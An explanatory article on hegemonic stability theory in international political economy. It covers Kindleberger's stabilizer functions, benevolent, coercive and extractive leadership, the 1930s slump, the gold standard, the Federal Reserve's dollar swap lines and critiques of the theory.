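# Hegemonic stability theory and benevolent versus coercive hegemony

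## What do benevolent and coercive hegemony mean?

Hegemonic stability theory, from the field of international political economy, holds that an open and stable world economy is most likely when one state is far more powerful than the rest. Its supporters point to Britain in the late nineteenth century and the United States in the first decades after 1945, which each kept trade and payments relatively open. Between the two world wars no state led, and the world economy broke down. Webb and Krasner (1989), in *Hegemonic stability theory*, called it the most prominent approach among American political scientists to postwar economic relations among the advanced capitalist countries. Scholars who rejected the theory still tested their own explanations against it.

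The hegemon (from a Greek verb meaning "to lead") is the theory's dominant state, one much larger or more capable than any other in the system and able to shape the rules under which the rest deal with one another. Krasner (1976), in *State Power and the Structure of International Trade*, used a narrower definition for trade: a single state "much larger and relatively more advanced than its trading partners". Neither definition gives a threshold for predominance. Scholars have measured it by the size of a state's economy, its income per head, its growth rate and its shares of world trade, foreign investment and monetary reserves, and these measures may not agree. In Webb and Krasner's figures, American output was 316 per cent of Soviet output in 1951 and 187 per cent in 1984, and one could reasonably call either predominance. The theory's founders disagreed about when the United States lost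 its position. Krasner dated the start of serious decline as early as 1960, while the economist Charles Kindleberger put the end of American hegemony somewhere between 1963 and 1971.

A state may also have the means to lead and decline to use them. Kindleberger thought this was true of the United States between the wars.

### Public goods, free riding and rents

The theory's best-known argument comes from the economics of public goods. Nobody can practicably keep others from enjoying a public good, such as street lighting, and one person's enjoyment leaves no less for the rest. In *Hegemons, Leaders and Followers*, Hausken and Plümper (1996) repeat Kindleberger's list of public goods for the world economy, which includes an open trading system, well-defined property rights, an international money and proper action in an economic crisis.

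Countries can free ride on public goods of this kind, enjoying them without helping to pay for them. A small country's contribution will barely change the chance that the world gets a stable monetary system. The country will benefit from the stability if others supply it, so it is tempted to keep its money. In a world of small and medium-sized countries, every government faces the same temptation, so the good is undersupplied even though all of them want it.

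The economist Mancur Olson worked out this logic in 1965 and noted an exception, the "privileged group", in which at least one member gains enough from a public good to pay for it alone. The economic form of hegemonic stability theory is the claim that a hegemon makes the world a privileged group.

The political scientist John Conybeare objected that free trade is not a public good, because a government can impose a tariff or a quota on one country and spare another. On that view, access to a large market is closer to a club good, which many can share without using it up but from which outsiders can be excluded. Hausken and Plümper take a middle position, arguing that openness behaves much like a public good as long as nobody makes the effort to exclude others, which requires a deliberate political act and money for monitoring and enforcement. They regard monetary affairs as the only area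 where exclusion is impossible. The classification matters because a leader that can exclude others can also demand something in return for access.

How much a leading state can demand from weaker states depends on their alternatives. Krasner's account of trade is based on the cost of closure, which is the income a state would lose if trade stopped, plus the cost of moving workers and capital into other work. These losses are heavy for a small state that trades a large part of what it produces. A large, developed state loses much less, so it can threaten to close its market and ask for something in return for keeping it open. If a weaker state has a poor outside option, meaning what it can fall back on if it refuses, the leader can collect a rent. A rent is the income a state gains from its position of power, beyond what it would earn if others had alternatives.

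### Where the theory came from

Three American scholars reached similar conclusions within about three years. Cohen's (2008) history of the debate, *A Really Big Question*, puts Kindleberger first. Kindleberger had helped to plan the Marshall Plan, the American aid programme for Europe after the Second World War. In *The World in Depression* (1973), he argued that the slump of the 1930s was so deep and long because Britain could no longer stabilise the world economy and the United States was unwilling to. He held that stability required "one stabilizer", a country willing to carry more than its share of the burden, for instance by buying other countries' goods and lending to them in bad times.

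The political scientist Robert Gilpin agreed in 1975 that a liberal world economy needs a power to manage it. He added that great national economies had become dominant one after another, and that powerful states pursuing their own interests had driven the change from one economic order to the next. Krasner, in a 1976 article that dealt only with trade, argued that openness is most likely while a hegemonic state is rising.

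Kindleberger, Gilpin and Krasner were all influenced by the collapse of the Bretton Woods system, the postwar arrangement of exchange rates built around the dollar. They wrote within a few years of the collapse, which many observers took as the beginning of the end of American dominance, and all three expected American decline to make the world economy less open and less stable. *Hegemonic Stability Theories of the International Monetary System*, a paper from the National Bureau of Economic Research, sets out the monetary form of the argument, in which British dominance explains why the gold standard lasted and American dominance explains why Bretton Woods lasted a quarter-century.

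Robert Keohane, a political scientist from the same circle and a critic of the theory, named it in a 1980 paper. He summarised it as the claim that the dominance of a single country is most favourable to strong international regimes, with fairly precise rules that states mostly obey. A regime is the set of principles, norms, rules and procedures around which governments' expectations converge in an area such as trade or money. Keohane did not accept that such regimes need a hegemon to keep them going. He did think hegemony involved cooperation, and wrote in *After Hegemony* (1984) that it depends on "a certain kind of asymmetrical cooperation", which a successful hegemon supports and maintains. In *The old IPE and the new* (2009), Keohane described the field's founders as young friends who had no wish to agree with one another, and conceded that their evidence was loose and sketchy by later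 standards.

### Two versions: collective goods and security

Webb and Krasner distinguish two theories that are both called hegemonic stability theory. In Kindleberger's collective-goods version, every country would benefit from an open and stable world economy, but organising one is difficult because each country would like the others to pay. The hegemon solves this shared problem.

In the security version of the theory, attributed to Gilpin and to Krasner's earlier work, states may have no common interest in open trade. Openness may raise every country's income but raise some more than others, and a government that fears its neighbour will care about the difference. If trade strengthens a rival faster than the state itself, the state may restrict trade and accept the loss. A hegemon is so far ahead that it can open its economy without risking its essential security.

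Krasner argued that such a state would want openness, assuming that governments pursue political power, national income, economic growth and social stability. Openness raises the hegemon's income, and also raises its growth while its technological lead is widening. It adds to the hegemon's power because stopping trade would hurt other states more. It also disrupts the hegemon's society less than theirs, because trade is a small part of a very large economy and workers in a developed economy move more easily between industries. Small states will probably go along, because they gain a great deal from trade and have little power to lose. Krasner found medium-sized states hard to predict. Their response depends partly on how the hegemon uses its ability to "entice or compel" them, by offering access to its market or by withholding grants and undercutting their exports in other countries. He thought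 military force was an inefficient way to change another state's economic policy.

The two versions can explain the same event differently. After 1945 the United States let Western Europe and Japan depart from free trade while it kept its own market comparatively open. In the collective-goods version, this was a leader tolerating free riders. Krasner argued that Washington made the concession in exchange for keeping those countries within its sphere of influence against the Soviet Union. Webb and Krasner complained in 1989 that later scholars had focused almost entirely on the collective-goods version. Krasner was defending his own position, but Keohane's 1984 book, the most influential contribution of the decade, does fit their description.

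### Benevolent, coercive and extractive leadership

The terms "benevolent" and "coercive" describe who bears the cost of the order once it exists. Snidal (1985), in *The limits of hegemonic stability theory*, used these names to distinguish two strands of the theory. In the benevolent strand, the leader provides the goods and bears all or most of the cost. In the coercive strand, it compels others to contribute. Snidal argued that both strands must assume that the goods are public and that states cannot act together without a leader. He particularly doubted the second assumption.

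In *Beyond Benevolence and Coerciveness*, a conference draft that examines Snidal's text, Lanoszka (2011) compares the coercive leader to a government that taxes its citizens to pay for public services. Most people who pay taxes under threat of a penalty are still better off than they would be with no government. Lanoszka concludes that "coercive leadership" is an odd name for something every state does at home. He also doubts that consent can separate good leaders from bad ones, since a weak state that agrees to a strong state's terms may have had no choice.

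Snidal's strands match Webb and Krasner's versions only loosely, though Cohen comes close to equating them when he calls Kindleberger's theory benevolent and links coercion with the security version. A leader with security motives may pay for its allies, as the United States did, and a leader that wants only a stable world economy may still make other states pay.

"Benevolent" does not describe a hegemon's motive. In Hausken and Plümper's model, a purely self-interested hegemon pays alone whenever forcing others to contribute would cost it more than their contributions would bring in.

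"Coercive", by contrast, covers too much. Cohen uses it both for threats that make others share the cost of public goods and for power that benefits the leader at others' expense. These are very different for a weaker state, so it helps to add a third category, extractive hegemony, in which the leader takes more from others than its leadership is worth to them. The category has precedents. The economist Koichi Hamada's *A Simple Analytic of a Selfish Hegemon* models a less generous leader. It starts from the observation that Kindleberger and Gilpin assume a benevolent one, which is fairer to Kindleberger than to Gilpin. Stephen Walt's "predatory hegemony" is a recent version of the idea.

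Invented numbers help distinguish the three cases. Suppose a public good costs 10 to supply and yields benefits worth 20, which states share in proportion to their income. The leader has 60 per cent of world income, so it receives 12 and the other states together receive 8. The leader will supply the good alone, because its benefit exceeds the cost. Without the leader, no state would benefit, because even acting together the others would spend 10 to gain 8.

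| Case | Others pay the leader | Leader's net gain | Others' net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolent | 0 | 2 | 8 |
| Coercive | 5 | 7 | 3 |
| Extractive | 9 | 11 | −1 |

Let B be the benefit, C the cost, s the leader's share of the benefit, and T the payment from the others. The leader's net gain is sB − C + T, and the others' is (1 − s)B − T. The group is privileged when sB is greater than C. Leadership becomes extraction when T is greater than (1 − s)B, which is 8 in this example. The two gains add up to 10 whatever the payment, so the payment only transfers income between the two sides. Any cost of threats and enforcement reduces the total.

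The extractive leader in the table still contributes to the public good, which costs 10. It collects 9 and pays the remaining 1 itself. A leader can therefore spend everything it collects on a real public good, truthfully say that it contributed too, and still leave the others worse off than if it had never led.

Coercion can also secure a good that the leader would not provide alone. If the leader has 40 per cent of world income instead of 60, its benefit falls to 8, and it will no longer pay the full cost of 10. If it can make the others contribute 5, it gains 3 and they gain 7. Without coercion, the good would be supplied only if the others could organise it among themselves.

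Rents also differ from extraction. Suppose the leader in the earlier example still receives 60 per cent of the benefits, but the good yields 40 instead of 20, so the others' share is 16. If the leader charges them 12, it recovers the full cost of 10 and keeps 2. That 2 is a rent, because nobody would pay it if another supplier offered the same good at cost, but the others still gain 4 after paying the leader.

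The example treats "the others" as a single party, but in real cases a leader can charge some of them and not the rest. If the benefit in the original figures is split equally among four followers of equal size, each gains 2, and a payment of 5 leaves them 3 better off in total. If one country makes the whole payment, it ends up 3 worse off while its three neighbours pay nothing. The same leader is then extractive toward one state and benevolent toward the others.

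## Why did Kindleberger think the world economy needs a single stabilizer?

Kindleberger based his case for a leader on a single episode, the Great Depression. In *The World in Depression*, he asked why the recession that began in 1929, which resembled earlier ones the world had recovered from, turned into a decade of mass unemployment. He found several moments between 1928 and 1933 when a large country could have kept the damage from spreading by acting in time, but none did enough.

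### From falling prices to the failed conference

The trouble began in farming, well before the Wall Street crash of October 1929. Producers outside Europe had expanded during the First World War to replace lost European harvests. When European farming recovered in the 1920s, the world grew more wheat and sugar than it could sell, and prices fell. Countries such as Argentina and Australia earned their foreign currency from farm exports and owed fixed sums on foreign loans. As prices fell, they had to sell more to make the same payments, and the extra sales pushed prices down further.

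American lending hid the problem for a few years. Investors in New York bought large amounts of foreign bonds after 1924, and borrowers used the money to pay existing debts. Lending fell sharply in 1928, when the Federal Reserve raised interest rates and a booming stock market offered higher returns at home. Countries that exported commodities could borrow less and lost much of their export income at the same time. Some stopped exchanging their currencies for gold as early as 1929.

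In June 1930 President Hoover signed the Smoot-Hawley Tariff Act, which raised American import duties. Foreign countries could repay dollar debts only by earning dollars, and the tariff made that harder. Several governments retaliated with tariffs. Kindleberger objected less to the tariff's effect on trade balances than to its irresponsibility. In his view, it showed that the United States, the world's main creditor, did not regard the international economic system as its concern.

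The banking crisis came in May 1931, when the Credit-Anstalt, Austria's largest bank, disclosed heavy losses. Depositors and foreign lenders rushed to withdraw their money. A group of central banks lent Austria 100 million schillings (about 14 million dollars) through the new Bank for International Settlements, but the money ran out within days. France would lend more only if Austria gave up a planned customs union with Germany. The Bank of England then lent a modest sum on its own, for a week at a time.

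By then investors were also pulling money out of Germany. Hoover proposed a one-year pause in payments on war debts and reparations, but France took more than two weeks to agree. In July a large Berlin bank closed and the German government restricted payments abroad, which trapped British loans inside the country. Investors then sold sterling, and Britain left the gold standard on 21 September 1931.

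The Bank of England's failure to hold the pound's gold value damaged trust in every other currency that central banks held as a reserve. The economic historian Barry Eichengreen's 1987 paper, *Hegemonic Stability Theories of the International Monetary System*, traced the effects. About two dozen countries devalued soon after Britain. The National Bank of Belgium lost a quarter of the value of its £12 million and began selling its dollars too. Across 23 European countries, foreign currency fell from 35 to 19 per cent of reserves in one year.

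The last attempt at a joint response was the World Economic Conference in London in the summer of 1933. Officials there negotiated a temporary plan to stabilize exchange rates between the dollar, the pound and the franc. President Roosevelt had taken the dollar off gold in April and wanted American prices to rise, so he publicly rejected the plan in early July. The conference broke up without an agreement.

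Kindleberger thought Britain had the experience to lead, but the First World War had weakened its finances and its gold reserve was small. The United States had the gold, the export surplus and the largest economy, but neither Congress nor its presidents accepted the role of leader. He thought France could upset British leadership but was too weak to replace it. As each country protected itself, he wrote, "the world public interest went down the drain", and every country's private interest went with it.

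### The five functions

In 1973 Kindleberger named three things that a stabilizer must do. The first is to keep a relatively open market for distress goods, which exporters have to sell at almost any price. Exporters can still service their debts if a large country keeps buying these goods in a slump. If it closes its market, the goods go elsewhere, prices fall further and borrowers default.

The leader must also provide countercyclical lending, which means lending more abroad when business is bad. Kindleberger believed British lending before 1914 had roughly followed this pattern. Other countries earned pounds by exporting to Britain when investment there was strong, and borrowed pounds when it was weak, because British savers then put more money abroad. After 1929, US imports and US lending abroad fell together.

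The remaining function on the 1973 list is lending in a panic. Kindleberger took the idea from domestic central banking, where a lender of last resort lends against sound assets that temporarily have no buyers. Without such a lender, a solvent bank or government can fail merely because it cannot raise cash in time. The Austrian loan of 1931 was an attempt at such lending, but it was too small and the follow-up was too slow.

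The 1986 revised edition added two more functions, managing exchange rates and coordinating economic policies. A country that devalues in a slump makes its exports cheaper and may shift unemployment to its neighbours, which then have a reason to devalue too. Policy coordination addresses a similar problem. Under the gold standard, a central bank that was losing gold raised its interest rate to attract gold from abroad. Keynes pointed out that this worked only if its rate was higher than other central banks' rates. If every central bank raised its rate, none gained gold and business slowed everywhere.

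Kindleberger wanted one country to do all this because he expected shared responsibility to fail in a crisis. A panic can spread faster than governments can negotiate a rescue, as it did in Vienna, and when several countries could step in, each has a reason to wait for another to go first.

### Dominance and leadership

In a 1981 article, *Dominance and Leadership in the International Economy*, Kindleberger distinguished dominance from leadership, two ideas that the word "hegemony" conflates. Following the French economist François Perroux, he held that one country dominates another when the second has to take account of what the first does, while the first can ignore the second. Leadership means persuading others to follow a course that might not be in their short-run interest if they were truly independent. Kindleberger admitted that leadership involves some arm-twisting and bribery.

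By these definitions, the United States was dominant between the wars but did not lead. Its interest rates and tariffs changed incomes on other continents, while Americans could mostly ignore foreign governments' decisions.

Kindleberger was less confident about where leadership ends and exploitation begins. A country that supplies the world's money may think it is carrying a burden, while other countries see a privilege. The leader may also feel exploited by free riders. Kindleberger feared a shortage of leadership more than an excess of power, but he did not claim that leaders would always behave well. His definition of leadership leaves open how the costs are shared, so a country that meets it could be benevolent, coercive or extractive.

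### Would a dominant state discipline the others?

Eichengreen began his 1987 test with a game. Two countries have fixed their currencies to gold, and each must decide whether to devalue. A country that devalues alone takes some output from the other. Every devaluation also makes the monetary system less stable, which harms each country in proportion to its size.

Let g be the output a country gains by devaluing alone, c the total cost to the world of one devaluation, and s the smaller country's share of the world economy. If the larger country does not respond, the smaller one gains by devaluing whenever g is greater than sc. The larger country gains by retaliating only when g is greater than (1 − s)c.

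Suppose, for illustration, that g is 6 and c is 10. If the two countries are equal in size, each loses 5 in stability from every devaluation. A country that devalues alone gains 6 in output and loses 5 in stability, for a net gain of 1. The other country loses 6 in output and 5 in stability, for a total loss of 11. If it retaliates, it recovers the output, but the loss of stability doubles and both countries end up 10 down. The other country will retaliate because losing 10 is better than losing 11. The first country can foresee this, so it does not devalue.

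If the smaller country instead has 20 per cent of the world economy, it gains 6 from devaluing and bears only 2 of the cost, so it comes out 4 ahead. The larger country loses 14. Retaliating would raise that loss to 16, because the larger country bears most of the instability that any devaluation causes, so it does nothing and the smaller country devalues.

In this game, a hegemon therefore has good reason to stay in the system and little reason to punish countries that leave. Its best option is to pay them to stay. In the example, any payment between 4 and 14 leaves both countries better off than a devaluation would. The larger the hegemon, the more likely it is to prefer payments to threats. Hausken and Plümper reach a similar result.

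Countries that expect payment have more reason to threaten to leave. The results depend on small countries knowing how much retaliation would hurt the leader. In repeated dealings, a large state may punish one country even when doing so hurts itself, so that others believe it will do so again. Small countries that depend heavily on trade may suffer more from instability than their size suggests, which would make them slower to devalue.

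### Britain, America and the lenders behind them

The classical gold standard, which lasted until 1914, is the usual example of a monetary system under one leader. Governments fixed the value of their currencies in gold and promised to exchange one for the other. Eichengreen's 1987 paper cites an estimate that traders settled 60 per cent of world trade in sterling bills. When the Bank of England raised its interest rate, money flowed to London and the Bank's gold reserve recovered. Keynes compared the Bank to the conductor of an international orchestra.

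Britain did not impose the gold standard, however. It was almost alone on gold for half a century after 1821. Most other countries with silver in their coinage switched to gold after 1871, when new silver mines threatened them with inflation. The London price of silver fell 15 per cent in ten years. Britain's example and its capital made gold more attractive, but France and Germany adapted the standard to suit themselves.

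When the Bank of England raised its interest rate, central banks in continental Europe could raise theirs and draw money from poorer countries. Those countries had no financial markets deep enough to attract it back, so most failures to maintain gold payments occurred outside Europe and North America. Eichengreen concluded that only the countries at the centre enjoyed the system's stability, partly at the expense of its weakest members. He described this as a collective hegemony of Europe over the periphery, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that Britain supplied a public good to everyone.

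Britain also needed rescuing. In 1890 the London bank Baring Brothers nearly failed after large losses on Argentine loans. The Bank of England feared running short of gold and obtained £3 million worth from the Bank of France and £1.5 million from Russia. In 1907 a panic in the United States drained gold from London, and the Bank of France helped again. Kindleberger called the Bank of England a "borrower of last resort" in such cases. One could defend the theory by treating Paris as a second leading centre, but that would mean the gold standard had more than one stabilizer.

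The United States after 1945 fits Kindleberger's description better. It held 60 per cent of the world's gold, gave Europe 11.6 billion dollars under the Marshall Plan between mid-1948 and mid-1952, and accepted European and Japanese exports, even subsidised ones. But it was careful to limit its commitments. Keynes's plan could have required it to lend other countries as much as 23 billion dollars, but the final agreement at the Bretton Woods conference in 1944 capped its contribution at 2.75 billion. Britain, though nearly bankrupt and dependent on American loans, still won the right to devalue its currency in serious difficulty and to control capital movements.

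This period of clear American leadership was short. By 1965 foreign governments held more dollar claims than the United States could redeem in gold. The system itself caused this problem, because the world needed more dollars each year to finance its trade, and each additional dollar made the promise to redeem dollars in gold less believable. In 1967 and 1968 a group of countries sold $3 billion of gold to defend the official price, of which the United States supplied $2.2 billion. The Group of Ten, a club of rich countries, jointly organised that decade's currency rescues.

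Eichengreen accepted that a dominant economy had sometimes steadied the system, and he considered the interwar years the best evidence for the theory. But he found that a leader could act alone as lender of last resort only when it far exceeded its rivals, which had rarely happened. Borrowing Keohane's title, he concluded that the monetary system "has always been 'after hegemony'", because cooperation had always been necessary as well.

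### Did the gold standard itself spread the slump?

Many economic historians now give a different explanation of the 1930s, which Eichengreen developed at length in *Golden Fetters* (1992). A country losing gold had to raise interest rates and cut spending to protect its currency, but a country gaining gold had no matching duty to expand. France raised its share of the world's monetary gold from 13 to 28 per cent between 1928 and 1932, and by the end of 1932 France and the United States together held nearly 63 per cent. Other countries had to deflate to keep the remaining gold.

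The timing of recovery supports this explanation. Britain and the Scandinavian countries left the gold standard in 1931 and began to recover sooner than France, which stayed on it until 1936. This evidence is awkward for Kindleberger because keeping exchange rates stable was one of the five functions he gave the stabilizer. If devaluation was the way out of the slump, a lender that kept the pound on gold in 1931 might have prolonged a policy that was making Britain poorer.

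Kindleberger's defenders reply that the scramble for gold resulted from the lack of a leader. Before 1914 the Bank of England set its interest rate with other central banks' reactions in mind and managed with a small gold reserve. After the war London, Paris and New York each acted for themselves. A leader could have lent gold to countries short of it, or arranged for all countries to devalue together, which would have raised the value of the world's gold reserves without giving any country an advantage.

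*Hegemonic Stability Theories of the International Monetary System* gives two reasons for doubting this reply. Governments in the 1920s had to worry about unemployment and the rise of socialism, so they were less willing to sacrifice jobs for the exchange rate, whichever country led. A stronger Britain would also probably have been even keener to restore the pound's prewar gold value, as Britain did in 1925, so power alone would not have given the leader the right policy. The gold standard explains well how deflation passed from country to country, but Kindleberger's theory better explains why nobody relieved it.

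The two sides also disagree about whether a larger rescue would have worked in 1931. Britain quickly raised 650 million dollars in New York and Paris. In all, countries under pressure borrowed about 1 billion dollars from a coalition of creditors, roughly a tenth of the world's short-term international debt. More money might have kept Britain on gold if investors were merely frightened, though the sum would have been extremely large compared with earlier and later rescues. But if the pound was unsustainable at its gold value, more lending would only have delayed its departure from gold.

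Some economists doubted that a lender of last resort was needed. They thought that markets are stable unless governments interfere, and that the promise of rescue encourages recklessness. In *Hegemonic Stability Theory and Economic Analysis*, Eichengreen (1996) disagreed with Kindleberger about American leadership but defended him against these critics, arguing that investors can cause a panic while behaving rationally.

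In one of his examples, a country he calls Mexico has 20 billion dollars of foreign-currency debt and 8 billion of reserves. While investors keep holding the debt, the country can pay the interest indefinitely. If they all demand repayment, the reserves cover 40 per cent of the debt and the remaining creditors get nothing. Once a few investors start to sell, the rest have reason to join them, and the government defaults even though it could have kept paying the interest.

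Investors can also herd without a race for cash. Fund managers may copy one another because being wrong makes them look incompetent only if they are wrong alone. An investor with good news about a country may also sell its bonds after seeing 18 others do so, assuming that they know something. This nineteenth sale then looks like further bad news, although the seller had none.

Eichengreen saw such cases as grounds for public intervention, though he acknowledged that expecting a rescue might encourage bad lending. He treated the choice between a hegemon and a group of cooperating states as a secondary question. The paper makes Kindleberger's account of panics more credible but does not show that a single country has to stop them.

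### The dollar swap lines

A lender in 1931 had to part with gold, or with currency it had promised to exchange for gold. The Federal Reserve can now create dollars at will, and since 2007 it has lent them abroad through swap lines. A foreign central bank hands over its own currency, receives dollars at the day's exchange rate, and agrees to reverse the exchange later at the same rate and pay interest. The foreign central bank lends the dollars to banks in its own country and bears the loss if one of them fails.

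The Federal Reserve opened the first of these lines in December 2007 with the European Central Bank and the Swiss National Bank. After the American investment bank Lehman Brothers failed in September 2008, banks around the world struggled to borrow dollars, and by the end of October fourteen central banks had lines. The same fourteen had access in 2020, when the pandemic set off another rush for dollars.

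| | 2007–2009 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Without a fixed limit | Euro area, Britain, Japan, Switzerland (from October 2008) | Euro area, Britain, Canada, Japan, Switzerland |
| With a limit, in billions of dollars | 30 each: Australia, Brazil, Canada, Mexico, Singapore, South Korea, Sweden. 15 each: Denmark, New Zealand, Norway | 60 each: Australia, Brazil, Mexico, Singapore, South Korea, Sweden. 30 each: Denmark, New Zealand, Norway |
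| Most outstanding at one time | About 580 billion (December 2008) | About 450 billion (May 2020) |

In both crises the Federal Reserve acted as the lender of last resort Kindleberger had wanted, on a scale that nobody approached in 1931. This cost the Fed little, because the foreign central banks carried the risk and repaid the loans with interest. American banks and markets also benefited when calm returned. The Fed's lending therefore resembles the behavior of Olson's privileged group more than a sacrifice for the world's benefit.

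The calm was largely a public good. When European banks can borrow dollars, they have less need to sell assets in a hurry or call in loans to other countries, and nobody can confine that benefit to the countries with swap lines. Access to the dollars is a club good, because the Federal Reserve can create dollars for one borrower without having less for another, and it chooses who may borrow. Iceland asked for a swap line in 2008, as its banks were collapsing, and the Federal Reserve refused.

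Economic need does not fully explain which countries receive central bank swap lines. In *Selective Swap Arrangements and the Global Financial Crisis* (2010), Joshua Aizenman and Gurnain Pasricha found that American banks' exposure to emerging economies was the most important factor in which of them were chosen in 2008. Horvath (2026), in *Geopolitics of Central Bank Foreign Exchange Swap Line Networks*, argues that alliances and strategic partnerships matter alongside trade and financial stability. He contrasts the American network, which protects the dollar-centred financial order, with China's, which mainly promotes the international use of the renminbi.

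In 2020 the Federal Reserve widened access somewhat by offering dollars to other foreign central banks against American government bonds. That helps countries that already own such bonds, but a country with neither these bonds nor a swap line still has to rely on its own reserves, a regional arrangement or the International Monetary Fund.

Washington could also bargain over access to the Federal Reserve's swap lines. According to an Asia Times article, open doubts about the lines began in March 2025, after transatlantic disputes over NATO, Ukraine and trade. That month, a think-tank report to the European Parliament considered a scenario in which Washington politicized access. *覇権不在の経済的帰結は･･･* (Kono, 2026), a Japanese newspaper-style column on the economic consequences of an absent hegemon, reports that major central banks now doubt whether the Federal Reserve would act as it did before.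 These doubts concern a future crisis, since the Federal Reserve did not withdraw the main lines in 2008 or 2020, when central banks drew on them most heavily.

### The Kindleberger trap in reverse

The fear of a missing stabilizer is now called the "Kindleberger trap", a term that Brookings' *Global economic governance* (2026) credits to the political scientist Joseph Nye. Nye used it in 2017 for the danger that a rising China would fail to supply international public goods, as the United States had failed to do in the 1930s. In *The US, China and the Kindleberger Trap*, Buti and Bertoldi (2026) warn that even if the two countries agree to avoid a conflict, they may still leave nobody in charge of the world economy.

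David Lubin of the London think tank Chatham House thinks the roles have reversed since the 1930s, when the declining power was unable to lead and the rising power was unwilling. According to *The ‘reverse Kindleberger Trap’*, a digest of his article by the Mexican university observatory Observatorio Global UDLAP, Lubin thinks China has growing ambitions but lacks the financial capacity to stabilise the system, because the renminbi's international role is still limited. In his view, the United States has the capacity but may be unwilling to use it beyond its immediate interests, or may help only its political friends.

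Lubin's more unusual worry, in *The 'reverse Kindleberger Trap'* (2026), is that a crisis might begin in the United States. He expects such a crisis to drive capital out of the country and the dollar to fall substantially. The likely trigger is a loss of confidence in American government debt, the asset that investors usually buy for safety. In past crises investors bought dollars, which Chatham House's *Dollar dominance is surviving the Iran war* attributes to the ease of trading in American markets and the Federal Reserve's unmatched ability to lend in an emergency.

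An outflow would change the leader's incentives as well as its resources. In 2008 the Federal Reserve could create hundreds of billions of dollars for foreigners at a time when investors around the world wanted to hold them. If investors were selling dollars and the currency was falling, creating more might add to inflation at home, and lending to foreign central banks would be harder to defend in Congress. Foreign banks with dollar debts could still need help.

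The record so far gives some reason to doubt this forecast. The crisis of 2008 also began in the United States, and investors bought dollars. According to an article in New Left Review, the dollar's hold on the world economy has tightened after successive crises, including American ones, partly because no other currency is ready to replace it. Liang and Gallagher (2026), in *Global Imbalances Reconsidered*, consider fears of an imminent "sudden stop" in lending to the United States overstated, because foreign demand for American assets has remained strong. They also find that private investors who care about price are becoming more important among the buyers. In a panic, the Federal Reserve may have less reason to count on these investors than on foreign governments that hold dollars as reserves.

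## Does cooperation need a hegemon at all?

Snidal argued in 1985 that cooperation does not need a hegemon, and regarded hegemony as a special case of international cooperation. He disputed the theory's assumptions that the goods a hegemon provides are public and that states cannot act together without a leader. The theory covers fewer cases than its founders believed if the goods are not public, and it may be wrong even about the cases it covers if states can organise themselves.

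### Shutting countries out

Conybeare thought free trade was not a public good, both because individual countries can be excluded from it and because countries compete for its benefits. Under the North American trade agreement of the 1990s, for example, Mexico could sell to the United States on better terms than most other countries. It stood to lose that advantage if Washington offered the same terms to the rest of Latin America.

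*Choosing How to Cooperate* (Stone, Slantchev and London 2008) cites China's and Russia's long efforts to join the World Trade Organization (WTO), whose members promise one another access to their markets. The members kept both countries waiting for years while continuing to trade among themselves under WTO rules.

Governments can still choose to make openness work like a public good. Under the most-favoured-nation rule, a WTO member that lowers a duty for one member must normally lower it for all of them. A small country can therefore benefit from the concessions larger ones exchange while offering little itself. Stone and colleagues take up the political scientist Kenneth Oye's argument that large countries tolerate this because bargaining with each partner separately would be too burdensome. The number of possible pairs rises from 45 among ten countries to 4,950 among a hundred.

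Excluding a state from a benefit is therefore harder in some areas than in others. The United States could not plausibly have threatened to abandon Monaco to the Soviet Union for failing to contribute to Western defence, because the armies that protected France protected Monaco too. The public-goods assumption fits military protection or calming a financial panic much better than it fits trade.

### Would a hegemon want free trade?

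Conybeare also doubted that a dominant state would choose open trade if it cared only about its own income. His argument rests on the optimal tariff, an old result in economics about countries large enough to affect the prices they pay.

When such a country imports more steel, the price of every tonne rises because foreign producers have to expand. Suppose the country buys 100 tonnes at $100 each, and foreign supply has an elasticity of 4, so a 1 per cent rise in price increases supply by 4 per cent. To buy 101 tonnes, the country must pay about $100.25 for each, which raises its total bill from $10,000 to about $10,125. The extra tonne costs the country about $125, although the firm importing it pays only about $100.

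A tariff of 25 per cent makes the importing firm face the full cost. In general, if P is the world price and ε is the elasticity of foreign export supply, an additional unit costs the country P(1 + 1/ε). The tariff that maximises the country's own income is then:

t* = 1/ε

An elasticity of 4 gives a tariff of 25 per cent, and an elasticity of 10 gives 10 per cent. A small country cannot move the world price, so the elasticity it faces is in effect infinite and its best tariff is zero.

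With the tariff in place, the country imports less and foreign producers accept a lower price, so they effectively pay part of the tariff revenue. As *The New Political Economy of Trading and Its Institutional Consequences* (2013) points out, the gain comes at others' expense, and even an important country can lose if it sets the tariff at the wrong level. The world loses overall because some trade that would have benefited both sides no longer happens. A dominant state that wants income should therefore be more protectionist than its partners, which is the opposite of what hegemonic stability theory predicts.

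The formula assumes that other countries don't change their own tariffs. Suppose two equal countries can each gain 3 from a tariff that costs the other 5. If both impose one, each ends up 2 worse off than under free trade. Each would still keep its tariff whatever the other did, so they are in a prisoners' dilemma, where each side's best individual choice leaves both worse off.

Retaliation is a weaker deterrent when one country has much more market power. If the larger country gains 6 from its own tariff and loses only 2 from the smaller one's, it is still 4 ahead after a trade war. The economist Harry Johnson showed in the 1950s that this can happen.

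But the sums at stake may be modest. The economic historian Deirdre McCloskey estimated that Britain gave up at most 4 per cent of national income by choosing free trade over an optimal tariff in the nineteenth century. Douglas Irwin put the very short-run loss at about 0.5 per cent. He found almost no loss over longer periods, when foreigners had time to find other buyers and suppliers, and a gain if other countries followed Britain's example and cut their tariffs.

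Conybeare's theory also has trouble with the two most important hegemons, Britain and the United States. According to *Theory and the application of hegemonic power*, he admitted that it did not explain how they behaved. He accepted that a leader with political goals might prefer free trade, so the theory is of little use for explaining leaders that have such goals. It does show that size alone gives a country no economic reason to keep its market open.

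### Gowa's reply

In *Rational Hegemons, Excludable Goods, and Small Groups* (1989), the political scientist Joanne Gowa argued that the critics had overstated their case. She agreed that governments can exclude others from many of the benefits of cooperation, but she thought the public-goods model still captured two obstacles to free trade: each government's best policy depends on what others do, and governments cannot fully observe one another.

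A far-sighted hegemon may therefore not want the optimal tariff. Gowa drew on the economics of limit pricing, in which an established firm charges less than it could now so that rivals have less reason to enter its market. A hegemon that uses all its market power gives its partners a similar reason to develop other suppliers, or to form a trading bloc large enough to bargain with it. Conybeare had dismissed such long-run arguments as claiming that the hegemon is "not really a hegemon". Gowa found this unpersuasive, with good reason, since a state with great market power today can have much less in ten years if it drives its customers away.

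American support for what became the European Economic Community seems odd on this view, because a hegemon should discourage such blocs. Gowa suggested that the United States was taking control of something it could not prevent. By supporting the union early, it could insist that the Europeans treat American investors like their own, and American firms could then build factories inside the tariff wall.

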